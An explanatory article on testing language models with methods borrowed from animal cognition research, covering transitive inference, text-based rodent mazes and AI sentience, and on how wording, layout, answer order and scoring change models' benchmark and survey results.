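Mitchell complains that this sort of exchange, which took 17 years, is rare in AI research, where reviewers often dismiss a repeat of someone else's experiment as incremental. A model may also be several generations out of date by the time anyone checks the first result, so researchers have good reason to run the obvious controls before publishing.

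### Five principles, and what Mitchell adds

Rane and colleagues draw five principles for testing language models from research on animals:

1. Design controls as an opponent would. Researchers should think of rival explanations for their own results and test them, as Pfungst did.
2. Vary the materials. An ability such as reasoning by analogy should work across colours, shapes and objects, so success with one kind of item is weak evidence for it.
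3. Study the failures. "Can this model reason logically?" is a less useful question than when it does so, when it doesn't, and what those situations have in common.
4. Keep behaviour separate from mechanism. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow. Most definitions of teaching require the teacher to represent what the pupil knows, which nobody has shown in meerkats, so researchers call this "functional" teaching. Rane and colleagues suggest the same label for a language model that passes tests of reasoning about other minds.
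5. Meet the subject where it is. A fish shouldn't fail a test because it can't ride a bicycle, and researchers should adapt tasks to what a model can take in and produce.

The last of these also covers differences between individuals, which animal researchers often handle by testing the same animal under every condition.

Mitchell's list of six principles overlaps heavily with that of Rane and colleagues, whom Mitchell cites. Mitchell adds a warning that researchers tend to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that appears to be smiling is terrified, and a fluent chatbot can mislead an observer in a similar way. Mitchell also asks researchers to publish negative results, and makes the distinction between competence and performance a separate principle, whereas Rane and colleagues include it in their fifth.

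Mitchell also goes further on mechanism. A functional label lets readers know not to assume that the mechanism is human-like, but they don't learn from it what the mechanism is. Mitchell wants researchers to look for clues to the mechanism in behaviour. When Mitchell's group tested models on a set of visual puzzles called ConceptARC, it asked them to state the rule they had used as well as the answer.

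### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that researchers should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Comparative psychologists call this rule *Morgan's canon*. They would use it to explain the horse Clever Hans's apparent arithmetic as reading faces. Rane and colleagues recommend the canon for language models, and take it to mean that researchers should try simple explanations such as learned association before they consider reasoning or insight.

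One objection is that nobody has a good scale for ranking processes as higher or lower. The chimpanzees' 17 rules are each simpler than the idea of matching, but together they are more complex. The problem is worse for language models, which can memorise far more than any animal. Recalling an answer from the training data may be the "lower" process, but it may also require a large model to store an enormous number of facts.

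Critics also object that an explanation isn't more likely to be true just because it involves a lower faculty. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued in 2008 that researchers should prefer whichever explanation the evidence supports best, and suspend judgement when it favours neither. The dogs show why this matters, because the lower explanation, that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects, was wrong. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls a stubborn refusal to see human-like qualities in animals "anthropodenial".

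Morgan later clarified that his canon allows an explanation in terms of a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. The canon hasn't stopped researchers from crediting animals with many mental abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* opens with parrots that use statistical inference and jays that are fooled by magic tricks.

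The canon still has a practical use in AI research. Mitchell reports that comparative psychologists complain of a bias against "killjoy" explanations, which spoil an exciting result, and sees the same bias in AI. The canon can counter this bias by making researchers look for such explanations. But they should then run another experiment, since the canon doesn't establish which explanation is true.

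### Testing GPT-4o like a pigeon

Rane and colleagues tried out their principles on transitive inference, which means working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C. Researchers have tested primates, birds and insects for this ability, and most passed, according to Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically*.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They began with simple questions about a few letters, and GPT-4o got them all right. Next they gave it prompts that listed six comparisons linking seven items, and asked about pairs of them. The items were animals in their real order of size, animals in reverse order, or strings of eight random characters. The comparisons used either the word "bigger" or the symbol ">".

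In the last experiment they removed the words and symbols for order altogether, and taught GPT-4o as an experimenter would teach a pigeon:

1. They chose seven words with no natural order, here called A to G, and explained in an opening prompt that the model should try to choose correctly.
2. They showed it two neighbouring words, such as A and B, and it picked one.
3. The next message told it whether it was correct. A was always correct against B, B against C, and so on up to F against G.
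4. They repeated each of these six pairs 10 times in a mixed order, making 60 training trials, and varied which word came first.
5. They tested it on pairs it had never seen together, such as B and F.

The researchers ran the whole procedure 10 times with the words paired differently.

They left A and G out of the test pairs, because a subject could get those right without knowing any order. This is how often each word was the correct choice during training:

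| Word | Correct in | Wrong in | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 trials | 0 trials | 100% |
| B, C, D, E, F (each) | 10 trials | 10 trials | 50% |
| G | 0 trials | 10 trials | 0% |

A subject that simply prefers words with a better record will choose A (100%) over C (50%), which will look like an inference. But B and F have identical records, so the same subject can only guess between them.

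Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found this shortcut in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks to answer questions about neighbouring items listed in the input. The networks then did better than chance on new pairs that included an end item, but failed on pairs of inner items. If the test had combined both kinds of pair in one score, the networks would have appeared to make an inference they hadn't made.

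The design doesn't rule out every explanation based on reward. A is never wrong, so a learner soon comes to prefer it, rarely picks B in that pair, and rarely finds out that B is wrong there. The learner may wrongly pick F more often, because F's stronger neighbour, E, is wrong half the time. It may therefore end up valuing B more highly than F without any idea of an order. Allen (2006) describes how researchers refined associative explanations to fit a five-item version of this task, but thinks it unclear whether such explanations can account for how primates cope with social hierarchies of scores of individuals.

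Even animals of the same species may learn in different ways. Drake University's research page *relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, impaired such learning only in pigeons that weren't relying on reward values.

Here is how GPT-4o did:

| Task | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Simple questions about letters | 1.00 |
| Animals in their real size order | 0.97 |
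| Random strings | 0.92 |
| Animals in reverse size order | 0.78 |
| Trial-based task with feedback | 0.40 |

It learned each neighbouring pair within three to five trials, then did no better than guessing on the new pairs. Its score of 0.40 is below the 0.50 expected from guessing, but the difference could be due to chance. With 30 test answers, for example, guessing would produce a score of 0.40 or lower about 18% of the time.

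These figures come from the version that Rane and colleagues submitted for review. That version gives the distances between the tested words as 2 to 6, where neighbours are at distance 1. This range can't be right if A and G were left out, because the furthest apart of the remaining five words, B and F, are at distance 4.

### Did GPT-4o lack the ability?

Rane and colleagues' results show that GPT-4o's success at transitive inference depended heavily on how they presented the problem. Their stronger conclusion, that it had no general ability to make such inferences, is harder to defend.

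People also do worse when a problem contradicts what they know. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, showed 99 people statements ranking nine animals by weight, and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. Half the people got the real order and half got shuffled ones. Accuracy was lower with shuffled orders, particularly when the right answer contradicted the real weights. This doesn't show that those people can't make transitive inferences, so GPT-4o's drop from 0.97 to 0.78 isn't good evidence that it can't.

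A bigger problem with the trial-based task is that nothing in the 60 trials establishes that the words have an order. The pairs could work like rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but scissors don't beat rock. A model could reasonably treat the six pairs as separate facts that imply nothing about a seventh. Geerts and colleagues make this point about their own networks, and treat the result as evidence of what a learner tends to assume, not of what it can do. An obvious control would be to tell the model that the words have a hidden ranking and see if its accuracy improves.

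The task also changed when Rane and colleagues moved it from animals to a language model. Training changes an animal's brain, but GPT-4o learned only from the conversation, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed. Geerts and colleagues found that this difference matters a great deal in small transformers. When they trained a network's weights on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven images, it also got the other pairs right, and did better the further apart the two images were in the order. When the order changed every time and the network had to read the pairs from its input, it learned to find the matching pair and copy the answer. It could learn to make inferences from its input only if its training included pairs that required them. A closer equivalent of the pigeon experiment would train a language model's weights on the six pairs.

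Nobody seems to have repeated the feedback task on a later model. In *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, Rane and colleagues presented an early version of the study at a 2024 workshop, so the result is about a 2024 model that isn't a reasoning model.

The closest recent evidence is from Russin and colleagues, who tested 22 open-weight models, including some reasoning models. The study gave the models all the comparisons at once, so it didn't test learning from feedback. The models did better when they could reason step by step, and needed more reasoning for items that were further apart in the order. When the order in the prompt reversed a familiar one, such as American states by population, reasoning raised accuracy in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic.

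### What the pattern of errors can show

Russin and colleagues also show how much researchers can learn from failures. Someone who already knows how big things are can compare a windmill with a toaster more easily than a toaster with a kettle. Someone who has just read a list of strangers' heights may have to link one comparison to the next. Each link is a chance to make a mistake, so pairs that are further apart in height should be harder. Accuracy should therefore rise with distance when sizes are compared directly and fall when comparisons have to be linked.

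In one experiment, 40 people learned from feedback which of seven pictures some imaginary aliens preferred. When later tested on those pictures without any clues, they were more accurate on pairs that were far apart in the order. They were less accurate on distant pairs when they had to work out the order of new pictures from clues on the screen. Language models showed much the same reversal. They did better on distant pairs when comparing familiar things, such as countries by population, but 15 of 18 models did worse on distant pairs when comparing people's heights from a list of new facts. As far as Russin and colleagues know, no animal other than humans has yet been shown to do worse on distant pairs when working out an order from new information.

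That seems to conflict with Rane and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o did better on distant pairs even when the prompt listed random strings. End items may explain the difference. In a list of seven, only two of the five pairs at distance 2 include an end item, but every pair at distance 5 or 6 does. A model could get all of those right by relying on the fact that one string appears only on the "bigger" side. Rane and colleagues excluded end items from the feedback task but not from this one. Russin and colleagues used lists of 11 and analysed only the middle seven.

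### Rodent mazes in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic rodent experiments into text. In the radial arm maze, a rat has to collect food from four of eight arms and remember which arms it has already visited. In the shuttle box, it has to learn that a signal precedes a shock and move to the other side in time.

The software draws the apparatus as a grid of keyboard characters. The model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay still, and by default it can submit up to eight moves at a time. It also has 500 characters for notes to itself. It receives rewards and penalties as numbers. The instructions are the same for all nine tasks and don't mention the goal, which the model has to discover.

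Bugaud tested 13 models. Random moves succeeded 38.0% of the time on average. The best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 68.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86.7%, compared with about 78.9% for rodents. The gap was widest in the radial arm maze, where no open-weight model got above 10% and Opus 4.7 got 100%. A researcher who had tested only the open-weight models might have concluded that language models can't keep track of where they have been.

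The comparison with rodents is much less reliable. Bugaud estimated the rodents' success rates from published learning curves, often converting a measure such as the length of a swim into success or failure, and calls the results rough reference points. The rodents' rates also reflect performance after several training sessions. The models' scores use whichever of three ways of drawing the maze worked best for each model on each task. Using only the view from above lowers those scores by about 5 to 15 points, which could eliminate Opus 4.7's lead of 7.8 points.

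Converting the tasks to text also changed some of them. In the water maze, a rodent has to find a platform hidden under the surface. In the text version, the platform is a visible symbol, and a simple search program that reads the grid finds it every time. Models also receive information that rats do not, including that they are in a behavioural experiment and should repeat whatever brings a reward.

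Bugaud included a useful control, a simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards. It scored 98% on pressing the right lever and 100% in the shuttle box, but 0% in the spatial mazes. A table is therefore enough to succeed at the first two tasks, which is the kind of possibility Morgan wanted researchers to check. Oddly, most of the proprietary models scored only 10–40% in the shuttle box. Bugaud suggests that they may be too cautious about acting early, but nobody has tested this.

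The setup also had a large effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 57% when it could see only its most recent step, and 20% when it could plan up to 16 moves at once. Each task had only 15 trials, but the gap is large enough that Bugaud treats the scores as describing a model together with its interface. A rat's score also depends on the maze, but rodent researchers have had a century to find out which mazes suit rats.

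### Where the analogy breaks down

Rane and colleagues anticipate the objection that language models are too different from animals for this research to help. They reply that animals are themselves extremely varied, and that the same methods have worked on many of them. The reply is convincing for experimental design, since Pfungst's control would work on any subject, animal or machine, that might be picking up cues from a questioner.

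Research on animal minds is a less convincing guide when researchers want to infer an inner state from behaviour. The difficulty is clearest for sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. No single test can establish that an animal is sentient. In an essay carried by YFile (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch explain that researchers look for many markers in an animal's behaviour and body. In an interview with Undark, *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch says that inferring feelings from such evidence is reasonable for animals that have nervous systems quite like ours and evolved as we did.

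A language model has neither, and it has learned from trillions of words written by people, including many descriptions of pain, what people say when they are in pain, and what persuades others to believe them. A model trained to produce similar text will produce the same signs whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this the *gaming problem*. Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that nobody has to worry that a mouse knows everything about what humans find persuasive. Imitation alone makes these signs unreliable as evidence of feeling, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

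The gaming problem is a strong objection to taking a questionnaire about feelings at face value, because a model that imitates an anxious person may not be anxious. It is a much weaker objection to tests of an ability, such as reasoning, if they use new problems. A model that gets new sums right by imitating a person doing arithmetic can still do arithmetic.

Some researchers have looked for evidence of feelings that doesn't depend on what a model says about itself. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a study, co-authored by Birch, that was inspired by an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of different strengths and noted when they abandoned their shells. In the new study, language models played a game in which they were told that winning more points could bring a penalty of pain, and the researchers looked at whether the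 models gave up points to avoid it.

Testing whether a model will give something up to avoid pain is an improvement on asking it if it hurts. But the pain in the experiment existed only as a word in the prompt, and the human writing that models are trained on contains plenty of evidence that people will make this trade. Birch accepts that there is no comprehensive test for sentience in AI.

Birch prefers to look beneath behaviour for what IEEE Spectrum's interviewer calls deep computational markers. *Uncharted waters*, an essay on AI consciousness, makes a similar proposal and adds that comparing animals may help. If consciousness evolved independently in several lineages, the comparison could show which features it requires and which are peculiar to people. Researchers would still need a theory of which computations matter, and they don't agree on one.

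For simpler abilities, researchers can rule out imitation more directly by training a network without any human writing. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small transformers only on comparisons between neighbouring items in a hidden order. Pairs farther apart in the order were easier for them, as they are for people, monkeys and rodents. Even when the transformers got every pair right, they were more confident about the distant ones. They can't have copied this from descriptions of human behaviour, because they had never seen any. This method can't be used to study a chatbot's expressions of distress, since a network that has never read human language can't express distress in it.

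## How much do wording, layout and answer order change the result?

Clever Hans's answers depended on the questioner's face, which wasn't part of the question. A prompt also contains many details that aren't part of the question, such as the order of the answer options, the letters that label them and the punctuation after "Answer". If a model's answers depend on these details, its score is a poor measure of the trait or ability being tested.

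Rewording a test item can reveal two opposite faults. A model may change its answer even though the meaning is the same, for example by agreeing with "I am talkative" but disagreeing with "I talk a lot". It may also agree with both "I am talkative" and "I am not talkative", which shows that it didn't respond to the change in meaning. Researchers have mostly looked for unstable answers, but stability alone is a poor standard because a model that ignores the question can also give stable answers.

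### Early findings on layout and order

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of layout alone. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts for the same prompt. One layout might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on a single line, and another might write them in capitals or start a new line after each. For each of 53 tasks, they tried 10 random layouts and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

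Layout could also change which model scored higher. When one of the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least two points, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points under a different layout. Sclar and colleagues therefore advised researchers to report a range of accuracies instead of a single number.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied the order of answers. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and read the probability of each answer letter. They then measured how much each model favoured the letter A:

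A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and P(A) is the model's average probability of choosing the letter A across all possible orders of the answers. Each answer is labelled A equally often, so a model with no preference for a letter has an A-bias of 0. With two options, a model that picks A 80% of the time, whatever A stands for, has an A-bias of 0.3. Every model had a substantial A-bias.

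The same averaging removes the bias from the answers. If the question is about sex, a model with that 80% preference for A will answer "male" 80% of the time when "male" is A and 20% of the time when "male" is B, which averages to 50%. After averaging, base models divided their answers almost equally on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

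A model has no sex and no children, so an even split between answers may be as good as any. But in opinion surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly divided opinions. A finding that a model represents moderates, for example, could therefore be a side effect of the model having no clear answer.

Early models also had trouble with paraphrases. Ananya's Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an experiment in which models judged whether one sentence implies another. The researchers used only sentences that the models had already classified correctly, and only paraphrases that both people and models judged to mean the same. Paraphrasing still changed as many as 58% of the models' decisions.

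### When the meaning changes and the answer doesn't

In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, to give each a different meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the changed versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models. These are some of the average ratings:

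| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor could get in | −2.4 | −3.5 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly mosquito could get in | 1.2 | −3.3 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
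| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the changes moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 for the original scenarios but 0.53 for the changed ones. A researcher who had used only the originals would have concluded that the model was an excellent substitute for human raters.

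The other models did somewhat better. Average ratings moved by 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. For Llama and Centaur, the correlation between original and changed ratings did not differ significantly from people's after correction for multiple tests, but a separate regression analysis did find a difference. The evidence that models respond differently from people is therefore much stronger for the two OpenAI models. None of the four models is a reasoning model.

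Schröder and colleagues think that models respond to similarities in text more than to similarities in meaning. GPT-4o-mini may instead have read "shave" as a misprint of "shame". The prompt included a warning that surprising words were not errors, which makes this less likely but still possible. A simple control would be to ask the model what happened in the scenario before asking for a rating.

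### How much of the instability comes from scoring?

The early studies of layout and order mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this method makes models look more sensitive than they are. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and, for multiple-choice questions, the answer labels and the requested form of reply.

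One template included an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows it will start with the word "I". If the scoring software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply, all four are unlikely, and the most probable of them may not be the option the model would give in its full reply.

Hua and colleagues also scored the replies with a language model, known as an LLM judge. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer.

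The difference was large on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 when the judge scored the answers. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracies, which can't be right if their standard deviation is 0.005. Twelve values with that range have a standard deviation of at least about 0.035, seven times the reported figure, and it is that low only if the other ten values lie halfway between the highest and the lowest.

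The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent. This table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template. The first three rows are multiple-choice benchmarks, where the usual scoring was possible only for the four open models.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
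| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The fair comparison, between the first two columns of numbers, shows a large improvement. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of the four open models still depended a good deal on the template. On MATH, the usual scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions, and the judge made almost no difference. The benefit therefore comes from reading answers correctly, which scoring software can sometimes do without a language model.

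The judge also reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 when Hua and colleagues tested an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, so newer models don't explain the result. Scoring probably caused some of the sensitivity in the early studies too. Sclar and colleagues found even larger differences between layouts when they scored the models' written replies, but their scoring was still rigid because it required each reply to begin with the exact answer.

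To check the judge, three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts mostly agreed with the judge's. However, correctness was identical across all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most probable token. (On MATH, the templates also came with different worked examples, so wording wasn't the only thing that changed.)

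Average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change. Suppose a model taking a 100-question test gets questions 1 to 90 right with one template and questions 11 to 100 right with another. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but 20 answers have switched between right and wrong. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a total score, but it matters a lot to a psychologist who wants to learn from the model's specific errors.

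LLM judges can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two judges each compared pairs of replies to 10 questions, under two sets of instructions with the same meaning. The preferred reply changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Hua and colleagues' judge was probably more reliable, because checking a reply against a known answer is easier than choosing the better of two replies.

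### Questions with no correct answer

Hua and colleagues' results may not apply to moral dilemmas or to personality-test items such as "I am talkative", because these have no correct answer to keep a model's replies consistent. A model that knows the capital of France can give the same answer however the question is worded.

The way answers are scored seems to affect the result. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared ways of getting survey answers from models. Answers taken from token probabilities were inconsistent when the researchers reversed or relabelled the response scale. Answers were most consistent when the software restricted the model to the permitted options, or when the model replied freely and a classifier matched the reply to an option.

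Even with sensible scoring, order can matter. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey, and all nine favoured options that came last. But *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, found that reversing the options changed average scores by only about 0.03 points. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in six models, except in GPT-5 mini. That model leaned towards the last option by up to 23 percentage points in yes/no questions but towards the first when it restated its view in its own words, so no fixed correction could remove both effects.

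Small average effects can hide unstable answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which the model could choose an answer or abstain. Using a single order instead of all three rotations changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of items, the order of the options alone determined whether the model abstained. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of statements. Swapping the two statements changed its choice in almost 9% of cases, while repeating an identical request changed it in 1.4%. The statements' scores in the two orders still had a correlation of 0.982, so one order would have been enough to rank them.

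Wording can have much larger effects. A 2025 study asked OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people but kills one. Its prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" A reasoning model said yes more often than GPT-4o, and the researchers suggested that reasoning might make models more utilitarian.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with several prompts. GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt 14% of the time and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. It answered yes 100% of the time when the prompt described the scenario, and 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". The reasoning models o3 and o3-mini answered yes at least 86% of the time to every version. Their apparent moral difference from GPT-4o came mostly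 from how the models handled the original prompt.

The versions aren't quite equivalent, although Himmelreich treats them as if they were. Someone can think an act is permissible without thinking that you should do it. This doesn't affect the conclusion about the trolley problem, because the version that described the scenario still used the wording "Should I?" But it complicates the result for a second dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a footbridge. GPT-4o-mini almost never answered yes to "Should I?" but answered yes 92% of the time when asked if pushing was permissible. The change in wording may have exposed an unstable answer, or the model may have responded to a real change in meaning.

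Stable answers don't necessarily reflect a stable judgment. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the trolley problem 88–100% of the time in all four versions, but it also answered "yes" when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance would produce, since the models disagreed with themselves on 4–13% of cases when given the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

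Reviewers who checked a sample of the rewritten stories agreed that the central conflict was unchanged. But changing the narrator changes more than the wording, because people may reasonably distrust an account that flatters its narrator. Human verdicts on both versions would show whether 24.3% is too many changed verdicts. The form of the request had an even larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

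A model may have no preference to measure. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two options they preferred. Depending on the model, 48–100% of the answers were neutral. If a researcher removes the neutral options, the model will still pick something, and it may pick the same thing every time.

### What makes a model more or less sensitive?

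Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for the causes of prompt sensitivity in 50 open models. They masked different combinations of words and measured how each combination affected the probability of the correct answer. For example, "green" and "hand" have a joint effect in "He is a green hand", where together they mean a beginner. The researchers then made small changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and measured the effects again.

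Sensitivity was lower in models that were larger, instruction-tuned or dense (meaning the whole network processes every token), and when the prompt included worked examples. Even when the final answer stayed the same, most of the strong word effects changed considerably. This suggests that a model can be quite unstable even when its answer doesn't change, though it isn't clear how often that instability would affect a test score.

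Adding worked examples is an easy way to make a model's answers more consistent, but it's risky in a test of attitudes because the examples may suggest which answers the experimenter expects.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied word choice using 12,000 instructions, each written in 11 versions. An LLM judge scored the replies out of 100. Instructions that scored higher on average also had less variable scores (R² = 0.70). Instructions that scored both high and consistently were more likely to use specialist terms and explicit directions, such as "Validate function parameters" rather than "Check the inputs". Rewriting prompts this way reduced variability by 40.7% in a coding task.

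Part of the relationship between average and variability may come from the scale, since scores close to 100 have little room to vary. Some of the 11 versions added ambiguity or unrelated information, so they weren't true paraphrases. The advice is still useful for practical instructions, but making a questionnaire item more specific may change what it measures. "I speak more than anyone else at dinner" is less ambiguous than "I am talkative", but it is a narrower claim.

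Even text irrelevant to the task can affect a model's answers. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, used a language model to write instructions about matters such as tone, ritual or persona, and banned words related to the task. They kept the prompts that gave the best results, produced variations on them, and repeated this for three rounds. On seven benchmarks, the selected prompts gave Qwen3.5-27B an average accuracy of 73%, compared with 60% for the best standard general-purpose prompt. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, they did no better than a standard prompt. Other irrelevant prompts, found by the same kind of search, made models choose the first option more often than directly telling them to choose it.

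Scoring may be part of the explanation here too. With one standard prompt, Qwen3.5-27B got only 54% on a set of school arithmetic problems, while a smaller model in the same study reached 90% with an irrelevant prompt. The larger model could probably do the arithmetic. The irrelevant prompts also told models to answer the question directly, which may have made their replies easier to score. Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts with large effects, so irrelevant text may usually have a much smaller effect than it did in their study.

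### Testing one item properly

An experimenter can check for both faults by testing a few extra versions of each item. For "I am talkative", the procedure might go as follows.

Researchers should write the paraphrases in advance. "I talk a lot" and "I'm a talkative person" are both reasonable wordings of the same item, and Himmelreich recommends registering the method before collecting data because a researcher who tries many prompts can report only the convenient ones. A language model can write the paraphrases, but it should see the answer options. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.6 Sol saw an incomplete survey question without its options and produced five versions that no longer fit them. The experimenter should also check that the wording has changed. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language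 Models* (2026), automatic paraphrasing left 9 of 62 English items unchanged.

People should check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original item. If the item is about being talkative, they should reject "I talk too much", which adds a criticism, and "I chat to strangers", which is narrower. Including a few deliberately bad paraphrases will show whether the checkers are paying attention. A stronger test is to have people answer both versions. If their answers differ, there is good reason to expect a model's to differ too.

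**Rotate the order and the labels.** *GYROval* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether models favour certain labels or certain positions. An experimenter can separate the two by using four layouts. Here, 1 means "disagree strongly" and 5 means "agree strongly", whatever letter the model chose:

| First option | Last option | Model that always picks A | Model that always picks the first option | Model that agrees slightly |
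| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Disagree strongly | E. Agree strongly | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E. Disagree strongly | A. Agree strongly | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A. Agree strongly | E. Disagree strongly | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E. Agree strongly | A. Disagree strongly | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| | Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Labels that run backwards look odd and may themselves affect the answers, so the experimenter should report each layout separately. If the options have no natural order, each should appear in every position equally often. *CCD-Bench* (2025) did this with ten options and found negligible position effects, but it pooled 17 models, whose biases could have cancelled out. It's also best to use every layout with every paraphrase. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that small changes to the instructions can strengthen or weaken biases such as a preference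 for one position.

**Include a change of meaning.** "I am not talkative" differs from the original by one word, while "I talk a lot" shares only one word with it. The negated version works like a reversed item, so a model that rates the original 4 should rate it about 2. Here are invented average ratings for three models:

| Item | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I am talkative | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
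| I talk a lot | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| I am not talkative | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The original item can't distinguish these models. Model Y's answer depends on the wording, and Model Z's doesn't depend on the meaning. Only Model X's rating is worth interpreting, and it still needs the other evidence of validity that any questionnaire needs. Political scientists already have materials like this. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a 2024 collection of political statements that includes paraphrases, negations and opposites.

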